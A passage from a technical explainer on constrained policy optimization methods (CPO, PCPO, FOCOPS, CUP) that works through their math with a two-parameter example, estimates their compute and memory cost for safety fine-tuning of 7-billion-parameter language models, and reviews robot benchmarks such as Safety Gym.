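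For a neural network even this is too hard to solve directly, since the surrogates depend on the parameters in complicated ways. CPO approximates them near the current policy. Let $x$ be the change in the parameters, $g$ the gradient of the reward surrogate, $b$ the gradient of the cost surrogate, and $c=J_C(\pi_k)-d$ the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit. Straight lines approximate the reward and the cost. The KL divergence needs a quadratic, because it is zero at $x=0$ and flat there. The Fisher matrix $H$ supplies its curvature. The problem becomes

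$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^\top x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12 x^\top Hx\le\delta.$$

The trust region is now an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit is a flat boundary that may cut through it.

The problem has as many unknowns as the network has parameters, but only two constraints, so it is easier to solve for the two multipliers. Write $\nu$ for the multiplier on cost and $\lambda$ for the multiplier on the trust region. (Earlier formulas used $\lambda$ for the cost multiplier. The papers on CPO and its variants use $\nu$.) For given multipliers, the best step maximizes

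$$g^\top x-\nu\,(c+b^\top x)-\lambda\,\big(\tfrac12x^\top Hx-\delta\big),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x=\frac1\lambda\,H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

With the shorthand $q=g^\top H^{-1}g$, $r=g^\top H^{-1}b$ and $s=b^\top H^{-1}b$, putting this step back into the expression leaves the dual problem, which has two unknowns however large the network is:

$$\min_{\lambda,\nu\ge0}\;\frac{q-2\nu r+\nu^2s}{2\lambda}-\nu c+\lambda\delta.$$

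When both constraints bind, the solution is

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{q-r^2/s}{2\delta-c^2/s}},\qquad \nu=\frac{r+\lambda c}{s}.$$

When the cost limit doesn't bind, $\nu$ is zero and the step is an ordinary TRPO step. The hard part is computing $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$, which CPO approximates without inverting $H$.

### One step with two parameters

Take a policy with two parameters, where $g=(1,1)$ and $b=(1,0)$. Raising the first parameter increases both reward and cost, and raising the second increases only reward. The policy is at its cost limit, so $c=0$. Let $H$ be the identity matrix and $\delta=1/2$, which makes the trust region a circle of radius 1.

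Then $q=2$, $r=1$ and $s=1$, so both multipliers equal 1 and the step is $(1,1)-(1,0)=(0,1)$. CPO leaves the parameter that affects the cost unchanged and changes only the other one.

A Lagrangian method with the same trust region also moves in the direction $g-\nu b$, but past constraint violations determine its value of $\nu$.

| Cost multiplier | Step | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
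| 0 | (0.71, 0.71) | +1.41 | +0.71 |
| 0.5 | (0.45, 0.89) | +1.34 | +0.45 |
| 1 | (0, 1) | +1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | −0.71 |

With the multiplier at 0.5, the step raises the cost by about 0.45 and breaks the limit. At 2, it lowers the cost unnecessarily and gains no reward. At 1, it is identical to CPO's step. So for a single constraint and equal step lengths, CPO's step and a Lagrangian method's step differ only in the value of the multiplier.

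The right multiplier also depends on how far the policy is from its limit. If the policy is 0.5 under the limit, CPO's multiplier is 0.42 and the step is (0.5, 0.87), which uses up the slack exactly. If it is 0.5 over, the multiplier is 1.58 and the step is (−0.5, 0.87), which removes the excess exactly. CPO can switch from one value to the other between two updates. A multiplier kept as a running total, with a learning rate of 0.5 and an excess of 0.5 each time, would take five updates to rise from 0.42 to 1.58.

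### Checking the step and recovering from a bad one

The proposed step is computed from linear approximations, so it may violate the actual constraints. CPO therefore runs a backtracking line search, which tries the full step and shortens it until the estimated cost and the KL divergence are both within their limits. Schulman and colleagues found that TRPO without its line search occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

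Suppose that in the two-parameter example the cost surrogate rises by $x_1+0.1x_2^2$, where the linear approximation omits the squared term, and that the policy starts 0.1 under its limit. CPO proposes a step of about (0.1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a cost increase of 0.1, but the surrogate rises by 0.2, which exceeds the limit. If each retry is 80% as long as the last, the third retry, a step of about (0.05, 0.51), keeps the policy within the limit and gains about half the reward that the full step offered.

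A policy exactly at its limit is worse off. CPO then proposes (0, 1), and any fraction of that step raises the cost a little because of the curve. A check with no tolerance would reject every fraction and waste the batch. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) describe this kind of waste in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*: CPO's approximations often lead to updates that break the constraint, and correcting them uses up samples.

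The line search can detect errors in the straight-line approximations but not in the surrogate, because it uses the same batch as the step, with states that the old policy visited. In the example of the robot near the edge, it would accept a policy with a true cost of 0.04 as long as the limit was at least 0.03.

Sometimes no step inside the trust region meets the cost limit. This happens when the policy is over the limit and $c^2/s>2\delta$, which in the two-parameter example means an excess of more than 1. CPO then drops the reward from the problem and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest:

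$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

If the policy is 1.5 over the limit, the recovery step is (−1, 0), which lowers both the cost and the reward by 1. The policy is now 0.5 over, so a feasible step exists again. The next update is the (−0.5, 0.87) from before, which brings the cost to the limit and raises the reward by 0.37. Achiam and colleagues justify the recovery direction as the one CPO's ordinary step approaches as the overlap between the trust region and the permitted region shrinks to nothing.

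### How much excess the guarantee permits

A standard inequality puts the average total variation distance at or below the square root of half the average KL divergence. With the KL divergence capped at $\delta$, the error term in the ceiling can't exceed a fixed amount. This gives Proposition 2 of the CPO paper, a per-update guarantee:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

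Suppose that $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, which are ordinary settings, and that the largest cost advantage $\epsilon_C$ is 1, so that in its worst state the new policy's choice of action adds one unit of future cost. The permitted excess is then about 1,400. But if each step's cost is between 0 and 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100 under any policy, so the guarantee rules out nothing. With the discount factor of 0.995 that Achiam and colleagues used, the permitted excess is about 5,600, while the largest possible total is 200.

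The squared factor makes the bound loose. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the error over a run of roughly 100 steps, and the other allows for an early change of action that sends the robot into different states for the rest of the run. A smaller $\epsilon_C$ would tighten the bound, and a policy that has barely changed gains or loses little in most states. But in this example $\epsilon_C$ would have to be below about 0.07 for the bound to exclude anything. It is also a maximum over every state, while the trust region limits only the average change, so a large policy change in a rarely visited state can keep it high.

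Proposition 2 also depends on conditions that a training run satisfies only in part:

- **A feasible start.** If the current policy meets the limit, standing still satisfies both constraints, so the update always has a solution. From far over the limit there may be none, and Proposition 2 does not cover the recovery step.
- **Exact expectations.** CPO estimates $g$, $b$, $c$ and $H$ from a batch. If the batch understates the average cost by 0.5, the update aims 0.5 too high.
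- **An exact solution.** The proposition is about the surrogate problem, and CPO solves an approximation of it with straight lines and a quadratic.
- **A correct cost function.** The bound applies to the cost as scored. If the scoring misses a kind of harm, the policy can cause any amount of it without breaking the limit.

Achiam and colleagues had trouble with the second of these even in simulation, with batches of 50,000 or 100,000 steps. On the ant and humanoid robots, one common way of estimating cost advantages greatly exaggerated the cost gradient, so CPO took unsafe steps. They fixed this by giving less weight to costs far in the future when estimating the advantages.

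They also built in a safety margin. In most tasks they used a small network to estimate the probability that the robot would soon enter an unsafe state (within the next 20 steps for the larger robots), added that estimate to the cost, and required the policy to keep the total within the limit. The margin made up for almost all of CPO's approximation errors, though CPO came close to meeting the limit without it. Dai and colleagues set Safe RLHF's cost limit below zero for a similar reason.

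In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO kept the cost much closer to the limit than its bound guarantees. The cost stayed near the limit in every task and followed it almost exactly in the two simplest. These results are evidence in CPO's favor, but they come from small networks. The theorem doesn't justify expecting the same behavior elsewhere, because it allows much larger violations.

### PCPO: improve first, then project

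The recovery step is CPO's clumsiest part. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020, a different group from the one behind CUP) removed the need for it. The method, PCPO, first takes an ordinary TRPO step for reward, ignoring the cost, and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the linearized cost limit.

In the two-parameter example, the reward step is (0.71, 0.71), and the nearest point that doesn't increase cost is (0, 0.71). CPO's step was (0, 1), so PCPO moves in the same direction but gains only 71% as much reward. PCPO used part of its trust region on a move that the projection undoes.

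Projection has an advantage when the policy is well over the limit. With an excess of 1.5, PCPO moves to (−1.5, 0.71) and meets the limit in one update, whereas CPO needed two and gained no reward in the first. But PCPO's step has a length of 1.66, well outside the circle of radius 1 in which the surrogates were supposed to be reliable.

This shows up in the theory. From a policy that meets the limit, PCPO has the same per-update guarantee as CPO. From one that exceeds it by $c$, the guarantee becomes

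$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;d+\frac{\sqrt{2(\delta+c^2\alpha)}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{2\,b^\top H^{-1}b}.$$

In the example, an excess of 1 makes the permitted error about 1.4 times as large. PCPO has a bound where CPO has only a recovery rule, but that bound is even looser than the earlier one, which was already too loose to rule anything out.

Yang and colleagues define "nearest" in PCPO either by ordinary distance between parameters or by KL divergence, which weighs a change by its effect on the policy's output. The guarantees are for the KL version. Both versions need the Fisher matrix because their reward step is the same as TRPO's.

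### FOCOPS: solve for the best distribution, then fit the network

The Fisher matrix enters CPO and PCPO because both express the KL cap in terms of the network's parameters. FOCOPS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, leaves the network out of the first stage. It asks which action probabilities would be best in each state if one could choose them freely. For given multipliers, that means maximizing, in each state,

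$$\sum_a\pi(a)\Big[A(a)-\nu A_C(a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_k(a)}\Big]$$

over probabilities that add up to one. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer directly:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that two actions are equally likely, that the first has a reward advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +1, and that the second has −1 for both. With $\lambda=1$ and no penalty on cost, the odds in favor of the first action go from 1 to about 7.4. With $\nu=0.5$ they go to 2.7, and with $\nu=1$ they stay even.

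The second stage trains the network to imitate this target by minimizing the KL divergence from the network's policy $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi^*$. Written out for one state, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k)-\frac1\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_k(a)}\big(A(a)-\nu A_C(a)\big)\Big]+\log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so its gradient is zero. The other terms contain only action probabilities and advantages, which PPO also uses, and ordinary gradient descent can minimize them. This requires no quadratic approximation of the KL divergence and hence no Fisher matrix.

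In theory, the target satisfies the same bound as CPO's update, but only if $\lambda$ and $\nu$ exactly solve a dual problem. Solving it requires $Z(s)$, a sum or integral over all possible actions, and Zhang and colleagues judge this impractical. In their implementation, $\lambda$ is a constant chosen by trial, and $\nu$ follows the Lagrangian method's update rule but is capped at a maximum value.

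In the FOCOPS derivation, the exact gradient for $\nu$ contains the current distance from the limit and the change in cost that the target policy would bring about. FOCOPS sets the second term to zero because the new policy is close to the old one. CPO uses this predicted change to raise its multiplier before a violation happens. Without it, FOCOPS can respond only to the cost of its current policy.

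### The likeness to KL-penalized RLHF

The FOCOPS target should look familiar. Treat a whole response as one action, and the same algebra gives the best policy in KL-penalized RLHF with a cost multiplier, the formula behind Wachi and colleagues' SACPO:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\nu\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $c$ is the cost model's score. The reference model replaces the old policy in FOCOPS, and $\beta$ replaces $\lambda$. FOCOPS uses advantages and RLHF uses raw scores, but for a given prompt the two differ only by a constant, which cancels when we normalize the probabilities.

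The remaining difference is that KL-penalized RLHF keeps its reference model fixed, while FOCOPS updates the old policy at each step. If FOCOPS reached its target exactly each time, with the same multipliers throughout, $K$ updates would multiply the starting policy by $\exp(K(r-\nu c)/\lambda)$. Ten updates with $\lambda=1$ would end at the same distribution as KL-penalized RLHF with $\beta=0.1$, and further updates would move the policy even further from its starting point.

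A language model trained with a KL penalty and a Lagrange multiplier is already being optimized toward the kind of distribution that a trust-region constrained update would produce. This formal similarity makes the two families less different, but it doesn't show that PPO-Lagrangian comes close to the ideal distribution, and it gives no per-update guarantee. It also leaves open whether the multiplier has the right value during training.

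### CUP: projection with ordinary gradients

CUP, which Jiaming Ji and Juntao Dai worked on before Safe RLHF, keeps PCPO's two stages but does not use the Fisher matrix. In Yang and colleagues' theoretical version, CUP first maximizes the reward surrogate minus a penalty on the distance from the old policy. It then projects to the nearest policy whose surrogate cost, plus an allowance for error, is within the limit.

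An extension of CPO's bound covers the way practitioners usually estimate advantages, which is to blend short-range and long-range estimates. CPO's bound is the special case that uses only the shortest range. For any other blend, the extended bound includes a factor that grows with the number of possible states, so it is even weaker than CPO's in large problems.

As with FOCOPS, the implementation is simpler than the theory. The first stage uses PPO's clipped objective. The second minimizes the sum of the KL divergence from the improved policy and $\nu$ times the cost surrogate. Yang and colleagues treat the predicted change in cost as zero, as FOCOPS does, so the multiplier again follows the Lagrangian update rule.

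The table shows all four methods applied to the two-parameter example, assuming that $\lambda=1$ for FOCOPS and that CUP's first stage takes the same reward step as PCPO's.

| Method | Fisher matrix | Cost multiplier | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Needed | Solved anew at each update | (0, 1) |
| PCPO | Needed | Solved anew in the projection | (0, 0.71) |
| FOCOPS as implemented | Not needed | Running total | (0, 1) if $\nu=1$, (0.5, 1) if $\nu=0.5$ |
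| CUP as implemented | Not needed | Running total | (0, 0.71) if $\nu=0.71$, (0.21, 0.71) if $\nu=0.5$ |

With the multiplier at 0.5, FOCOPS and CUP both exceed the limit, as the Lagrangian step did. They are the two methods that need little enough compute to suggest for a large network. Neither uses the Fisher matrix, but their working versions again rely on a multiplier that lags behind the cost.

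This may explain why Ji and Dai didn't carry CUP over to language models. Their implementation of CUP was already PPO with a running cost multiplier, plus a separate projection stage. PPO-Lagrangian keeps everything except the projection stage. Their CUP had no multiplier that adjusts before violations occur, so they didn't lose one by choosing PPO-Lagrangian.

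## What the trust-region step would cost on a model with billions of parameters

CPO and PCPO both use the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which has a row and a column for every parameter of the policy. The largest policy that Achiam and colleagues trained, for a simulated humanoid, had about 9,000 parameters, so its Fisher matrix has about 81 million entries, which fit on a laptop. For the 7-billion-parameter model in Safe RLHF, the matrix would fill nearly 200 million terabytes.

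No computer could hold that matrix, but CPO never builds it, even for small networks. To judge whether scale explains why safety fine-tuning doesn't use CPO, we have to count the memory and computation CPO's procedure needs.

### Using a matrix without building it

CPO needs the vector $H^{-1}g$, which is the solution $x$ of $Hx=g$. Schulman and colleagues find it approximately with a procedure that only ever multiplies $H$ by a vector. They write the matrix as an average over states of

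$$J^\top M J,$$

where $J$ describes how the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and $M$ how the action probabilities respond to those outputs. For a language model, a Fisher-vector product $Hv$ then takes three steps:

1. Work out how the model's raw token scores would change if the parameters moved slightly in the direction $v$.
2. Subtract from each change the average change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and multiply the result by the token's own probability.
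3. Send these numbers back through the network by ordinary backpropagation, which gives one number per parameter.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $v$ raises the first token's score by 1. The probability-weighted average change is 0.5, so step 2 gives 0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. If $v$ raised all three scores by 1, step 2 would give zeros, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the KL divergence of a small step is about half the variance of the score changes. In this example, half the variance is 0.125, and the exact KL divergence is about 0.12.

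The conjugate gradient method builds $x$ out of such products. It starts from zero, moves along the gradient, measures how far $Hx$ still is from $g$, and picks a new direction that doesn't undo its earlier progress. If $H$ has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $g=(1,1)$, the solution is $(1, 0.25)$, since the second parameter affects the output more strongly and should move less. The first iteration gives $(0.4, 0.4)$, which still points along the plain gradient, and the second reaches the solution.

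In exact arithmetic, the conjugate gradient method needs at most as many iterations as there are parameters. Schulman and colleagues stopped after 10 iterations and found that running more did not make the policy improve faster. Their neural-network policies had between 364 and 33,500 parameters.

TRPO runs this procedure once per update, for the reward gradient. CPO runs it twice, once for the reward gradient $g$ and once for the cost gradient $b$, because the formula for its cost multiplier combines both solutions. The Lagrangian method that Achiam and colleagues used for comparison ran it only once, for $g-\nu b$, because it already had its multiplier $\nu$ when the update began. Solving for the multiplier at each update therefore doubles the number of Fisher-vector products from 10 to 20, and each additional constraint would add 10 more.

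### Memory

Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, argue that TRPO requires too much memory and computation to be practical for language models. They did not run TRPO, and they make the argument in an appendix that answers reviewers' questions, while explaining how TRPO differs from their own method, CAPO.

To compute the trust-region step, the conjugate gradient method keeps five vectors, each as long as the list of parameters: the gradient, the current solution, the remaining error, the search direction and the latest product. At 7 billion parameters and 4 bytes per number, each vector takes 28 GB, for a total of 140 GB. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each parameter and a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which together take 84 GB.

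The comparison omits the weights for CPO and the gradient for Adam. With both included, Adam needs four vectors, or 112 GB. CPO needs seven, or 196 GB, because it has to keep the first solution while it computes the second. The 84 GB difference is roughly the memory of one H100, a data-center GPU, and Melo and colleagues used four of them. With either method, the reference, reward and cost models each add about 14 GB in 16-bit precision if they are the same size as the policy.

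"Prohibitive" therefore seems too strong a word for the memory requirement alone, at least at 7 billion parameters. But researchers have given up useful components to save less memory than this. Melo and colleagues report that earlier work dropped the KL penalty because it requires a second copy of the model, which would take about 14 GB at this size.

### Computing time

A Fisher-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Schulman and colleagues calculate that a simple implementation of TRPO with 10 products per update would use over 90% of its computation on them. They therefore computed the products on 10% of the data, which reduces the computation for all 10 to about that of one gradient. They reasoned that the Fisher matrix only measures distance, so a rough estimate does little harm.

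After the solves, CPO runs a line search. Each step it tries takes a forward pass over the whole batch, which CPO uses to compute the reward, the cost and the KL divergence. A forward pass takes about a third as long as a gradient, which also needs a backward pass that takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass.

How much this matters depends on how long the rest of training takes. Melo and colleagues timed their method on a model with 7 billion parameters. One iteration took 135.84 seconds, of which the model spent 55.50 seconds, or 41%, writing 96 responses of up to 1,024 tokens. Their own additions took about 4 seconds, which leaves 76 seconds for everything else. If we treat all of that as the cost of one gradient, we can estimate what CPO would take on the same hardware:

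| Seconds per iteration | Ordinary update | CPO, Fisher products on 10% of the data | CPO, Fisher products on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing responses | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Gradients | 76 | 153 | 153 |
| Fisher-vector products | 0 | 153 | 1,527 |
| Line search, three attempts | 0 | 76 | 76 |
| Total, rounded | 130 | 440 | 1,810 |

On this estimate, CPO with the 10% shortcut makes each iteration a little over three times as long. Melo and colleagues' four-hour run would take about 12 hours, or about two days without the shortcut. The 76 seconds probably include work other than computing the gradient. If the gradient took only half of that time, CPO's iteration would take about twice as long as an ordinary one. A better step might also reduce the number of updates, which would offset some of the extra time.

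Melo and colleagues object that the shortcut worsens the Fisher estimate, and this objection is serious for language models. In the humanoid task, 10% of a batch was 5,000 steps with 10 outputs each, or 50,000 measurements for about 9,000 parameters. In the language-model run, 10% of a batch is about ten responses and at most 10,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the estimate can cover at most a billion of the 7 billion directions in which the parameters can move. The estimated KL divergence is zero along the others, so the trust region would not limit the step in those directions.

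Practitioners usually handle this by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$, which makes it invertible. In directions the data don't cover, the trust region then limits only how far the parameters move. That is safer than no limit, but it no longer limits how much the model's output changes.

### When ten iterations are too few

Even with a perfect Fisher estimate, 10 iterations of the conjugate gradient method may not come close to the right answer. Yang and colleagues found a case where they didn't while testing PCPO on a simulated grid of traffic lights. The version that projects by KL divergence exceeded the cost limit by more than TRPO did, even though TRPO does not enforce the limit.

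They traced the failure to the Fisher matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. A high ratio means that some parameter changes affect the policy's output far more than others of equal size. When the ratio was high, 10 iterations gave a poor estimate of $H^{-1}b$, the direction in which PCPO corrects the cost. With 20 iterations, the estimate was more accurate and the policy stayed closer to the limit.

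A standard bound shows how quickly the problem grows. If the condition number is $\kappa$, the error after $k$ iterations, as a fraction of the starting error, is at most

$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\right)^{k}.$$

For $\kappa=100$, the bound is 27% after 10 iterations and 4% after 20. For $\kappa=10{,}000$, it is still above 100% after 10 iterations, so it guarantees nothing, and it takes about 100 iterations to fall to 27%. The method can do better than the bound when most eigenvalues are close together.

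The traffic network had hidden layers of only 16 units each and about 3,000 parameters. Its failure shows that 10 iterations, the number assumed in the time estimate above, can be too few even for a network that small. With 20 iterations per solve, the products on 10% of the data would take about 305 seconds instead of 153. We can't infer a language model's condition number from this failure, because it also depends on the architecture and the data.

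This weakness affects CPO more than TRPO. An inaccurate $H^{-1}g$ reduces the reward gained, while an inaccurate $H^{-1}b$ also gives the wrong cost multiplier. The line search can shorten a bad step but can't correct its direction.

### Low precision and sharded weights

Language-model training adds two difficulties that the robot experiments didn't have. One is numerical precision. The 16-bit format common in training keeps only two or three significant digits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Solving $Hx=g$ can multiply an error in the products by up to the condition number $\kappa$. A 0.4% error could become 40% for $\kappa=100$, and for $\kappa=10{,}000$ it could exceed the answer itself.

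Using 32-bit numbers largely removes this problem, which is why the memory count used 32-bit vectors. But the passes through the network would also need higher precision, and GPUs run considerably more slowly at that precision. The time estimate is based on computing the products at ordinary training speed, so it may be too low.

The other difficulty is that large models are often sharded, which means that each GPU stores only part of the weights. This helps with memory, since the five working vectors take 17.5 GB per GPU when spread over eight GPUs. But on every pass through the model, each GPU then has to collect weights from the others, and the amount of data moved doesn't depend on the number of responses. Using 10% of the batch therefore cuts the arithmetic of a Fisher-vector product by 90% but doesn't reduce this traffic. Twenty products require 20 more rounds of it, so if the connections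 between GPUs are slow, the shortcut would save much less than Schulman and colleagues' calculation suggests.

A team would also have to write the code for the trust-region step. Step 1 of a Fisher-vector product computes how the outputs change along a chosen direction, which ordinary training never has to do. Fast attention routines often support only the usual forward and backward passes, so the team might have to replace them with slower ones.

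### Training fewer parameters

These counts assume that training changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method from 2021, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, which are all that training changes. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 correction to it uses a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, which together have about 131,000 trainable entries.

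Rank-16 adapters on all the main matrices of a model like Alpaca-7B have about 40 million parameters. Each working vector shrinks from 28 GB to 160 MB, and all seven of CPO's vectors fit in about 1.1 GB, so Melo and colleagues' argument about memory doesn't apply to training with adapters. Ten thousand tokens are also enough, in principle, to provide information about every direction.

The argument about computing time mostly still applies when only adapters are trained. Each Fisher-vector product still has to pass forward and back through all 7 billion weights. Adapters skip the gradients for the original weights, which saves roughly a third of the work. They also don't guarantee a good condition number. In the usual setup, one of an adapter's two thin matrices starts at zero, so at first changes to the other don't affect the output, and the Fisher matrix has zeros for about half of the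 parameters.

Entesari and colleagues reduce the problem much further. They add a vector to a model's internal state just before the output layer and adjust it while the model is answering a prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. The Fisher matrix has one row per entry in the vector, at most a few thousand in typical models, and the calculation involves only the output layer. They used the method on models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. It steers a model rather than training it, but it shows that Fisher information can be used in a large model with little computation when few quantities change and they are close to the output.

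### Approximating the matrix

Another option keeps all the parameters but simplifies the matrix. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) treats the layers as independent and describes each with two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these two gives an approximate inverse for the layer. This would suit CPO well, because the same inverses work for both $g$ and $b$, so the second solve adds little computation.

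Melo and colleagues say that K-FAC would also need an infeasible amount of memory. For a model like Alpaca-7B, the smaller matrices take about 70 GB in 32-bit precision, excluding the output layer, and their inverses take another 70 GB. Together they take about as much memory as the five conjugate gradient vectors, so K-FAC saves time but hardly any memory.

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix takes much less computation and memory, since it needs one number per parameter. Adam already stores an average of squared gradients for each parameter, which can serve as a rough substitute for that diagonal. Computing $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$ then only requires dividing each entry of $g$ and $b$ by the matching diagonal entry, with no Fisher-vector products. CPO's formula still gives a new cost multiplier at every update, and the line search can still check the step's actual KL divergence.

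PCPO halves the number of matrix-vector products when it measures the projection by ordinary distance between parameters, because it then doesn't have to solve a linear system for the cost gradient. FOCOPS and CUP don't need these products at all.

| Method on a 7-billion-parameter model | Gradients per update | Fisher-vector products | Weights, gradients and working vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
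| CPO | 2 | 20 | 196 GB |
| PCPO, ordinary distance | 2 | 10 | 168 GB |
| CPO on rank-16 adapters | 2 | 20 | 1 GB, plus 14 GB of fixed weights |
| CPO with a diagonal matrix | 2 | 0 | 140 GB |
| FOCOPS | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
| CUP | 2 | 0 | 112 GB |

Scale is thus a good reason not to run CPO, or either version of PCPO, on all the weights of a language model. A well-funded laboratory could afford to do so at 7 billion parameters, but the run would be slower and the accuracy of the solution doubtful. Running CPO on adapters needs a manageable amount of memory but is still slow.

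The argument from scale does not rule out FOCOPS, CUP or CPO with a diagonal matrix. The diagonal version of CPO would lose the accurate trust region and therefore the per-update guarantee, but that guarantee was already too loose to rule anything out in the robot tasks. It would keep a cost multiplier that doesn't depend on past violations, which Lagrangian methods lack. Computing this multiplier takes only one more gradient and 28 GB of memory, so computation alone is a weak reason to omit it.

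## Head-to-head tests on simulated robots

Robot policies are small enough to train with either family of methods, so tests on simulated robots can show which family controls cost better when computation is no obstacle. The experiments in the CPO paper favored CPO. A larger benchmark two years later, which CPO's first author helped write, favored Lagrangian methods. Later comparisons have had mixed results.

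### CPO's own experiments

Achiam and colleagues built two tasks. In Circle, the running task from earlier, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a central strip. For the four-legged ant, the circle has a radius of 10 and the strip extends only 3 to either side of the center, so the ant can't follow the whole circle without leaving the strip. In Gather, a robot gets a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. They trained a point mass and the ant on both tasks, and a humanoid on Circle only. They ran each experiment with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

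The Lagrangian baseline used the same trust-region step, line search and batch size as CPO, so the two differed only in how they set the multiplier. Achiam and colleagues ran both methods themselves, trying two learning rates for the baseline's multiplier and reporting results for the better one, 0.01.

CPO kept the cost near the limit in every task. The baseline usually ended within the limit, but it overshot or overcorrected during training. It failed most clearly in Ant-Circle, where the ant roughly met the limit for about 350 updates because it could not yet run. When the ant learned to run, its cost spiked before the multiplier could adjust.

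In the point-mass tasks, Achiam and colleagues also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0, which kept the cost within the limit but greatly reduced the reward. That starting value was extreme because the multiplier falls so slowly. In Point-Circle the limit is 5, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the multiplier can fall by at most 0.05 per update, and after 1,000 updates it would still be at least 950. The test shows that a huge, nearly permanent penalty hurts reward, but it provides little evidence about moderate starting values. Achiam and colleagues argue more convincingly that even a high multiplier eventually falls during a long safe stretch, so a robot that then learns a risky new skill can exceed the cost limit before the multiplier rises enough to prevent it.

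### Safety Gym

The next comparison used OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a suite of tasks released in November 2019. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the suite and test five algorithms on its 18 constrained tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simple point robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "doggo" has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, which are sparse in half of the tasks and dense in the other half. Each episode has a random layout and lasts 1,000 steps. The limit was 25 steps with unsafe interactions per episode, or 2.5%.

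Ray and colleagues scaled the results so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. A method's violation score is the amount by which its cost exceeds the limit, divided by PPO's excess. With a limit of 25, if PPO ended with a cost of 65 and another method with 45, that method would score 20/40, or 0.5. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with three seeds each.

| Method | Return | Violation at the end | Cost rate over all of training |
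|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The fairest comparison is between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, since both take TRPO's trust-region step. TRPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit on average, while CPO exceeded it by more than half as much as PPO did. The last column, which gives the cost rate over all of training, is even worse for CPO, because its per-update constraint should have helped it there. CPO's rate was about 2.4 times TRPO-Lagrangian's.

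Ray and colleagues call the result surprising and note that it contradicts the CPO paper. They attribute it to approximation errors that kept CPO from fully meeting the limit on virtually every task, and they infer that these tasks are harder than the earlier ones. They also left out a network that CPO's original experiments used to predict upcoming danger and provide a safety margin. This may have hurt CPO, but the Lagrangian methods did not use one either.

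CPO earned more than twice the return of either Lagrangian method. But Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below any policy that meets it, so by their rule the extra return doesn't make up for CPO's violations. The Lagrangian methods, though, sometimes met the limit while earning almost no return. With the four-legged robot, TRPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.05 and PPO-Lagrangian's was 0.00. CPO's was 0.55, but its violation score was 1.07, slightly worse than with no limit. With the point robot, however, TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.57 and a violation score of 0.01.

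All of this came from hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warn that the results don't show the best each algorithm can do.

### Why prediction errors hurt CPO more

Both kinds of method work from imperfect estimates, and Ray and colleagues don't explain why the errors hurt CPO more. One likely reason is that CPO relies on a prediction of how the next step will change the cost and keeps no record of past prediction errors.

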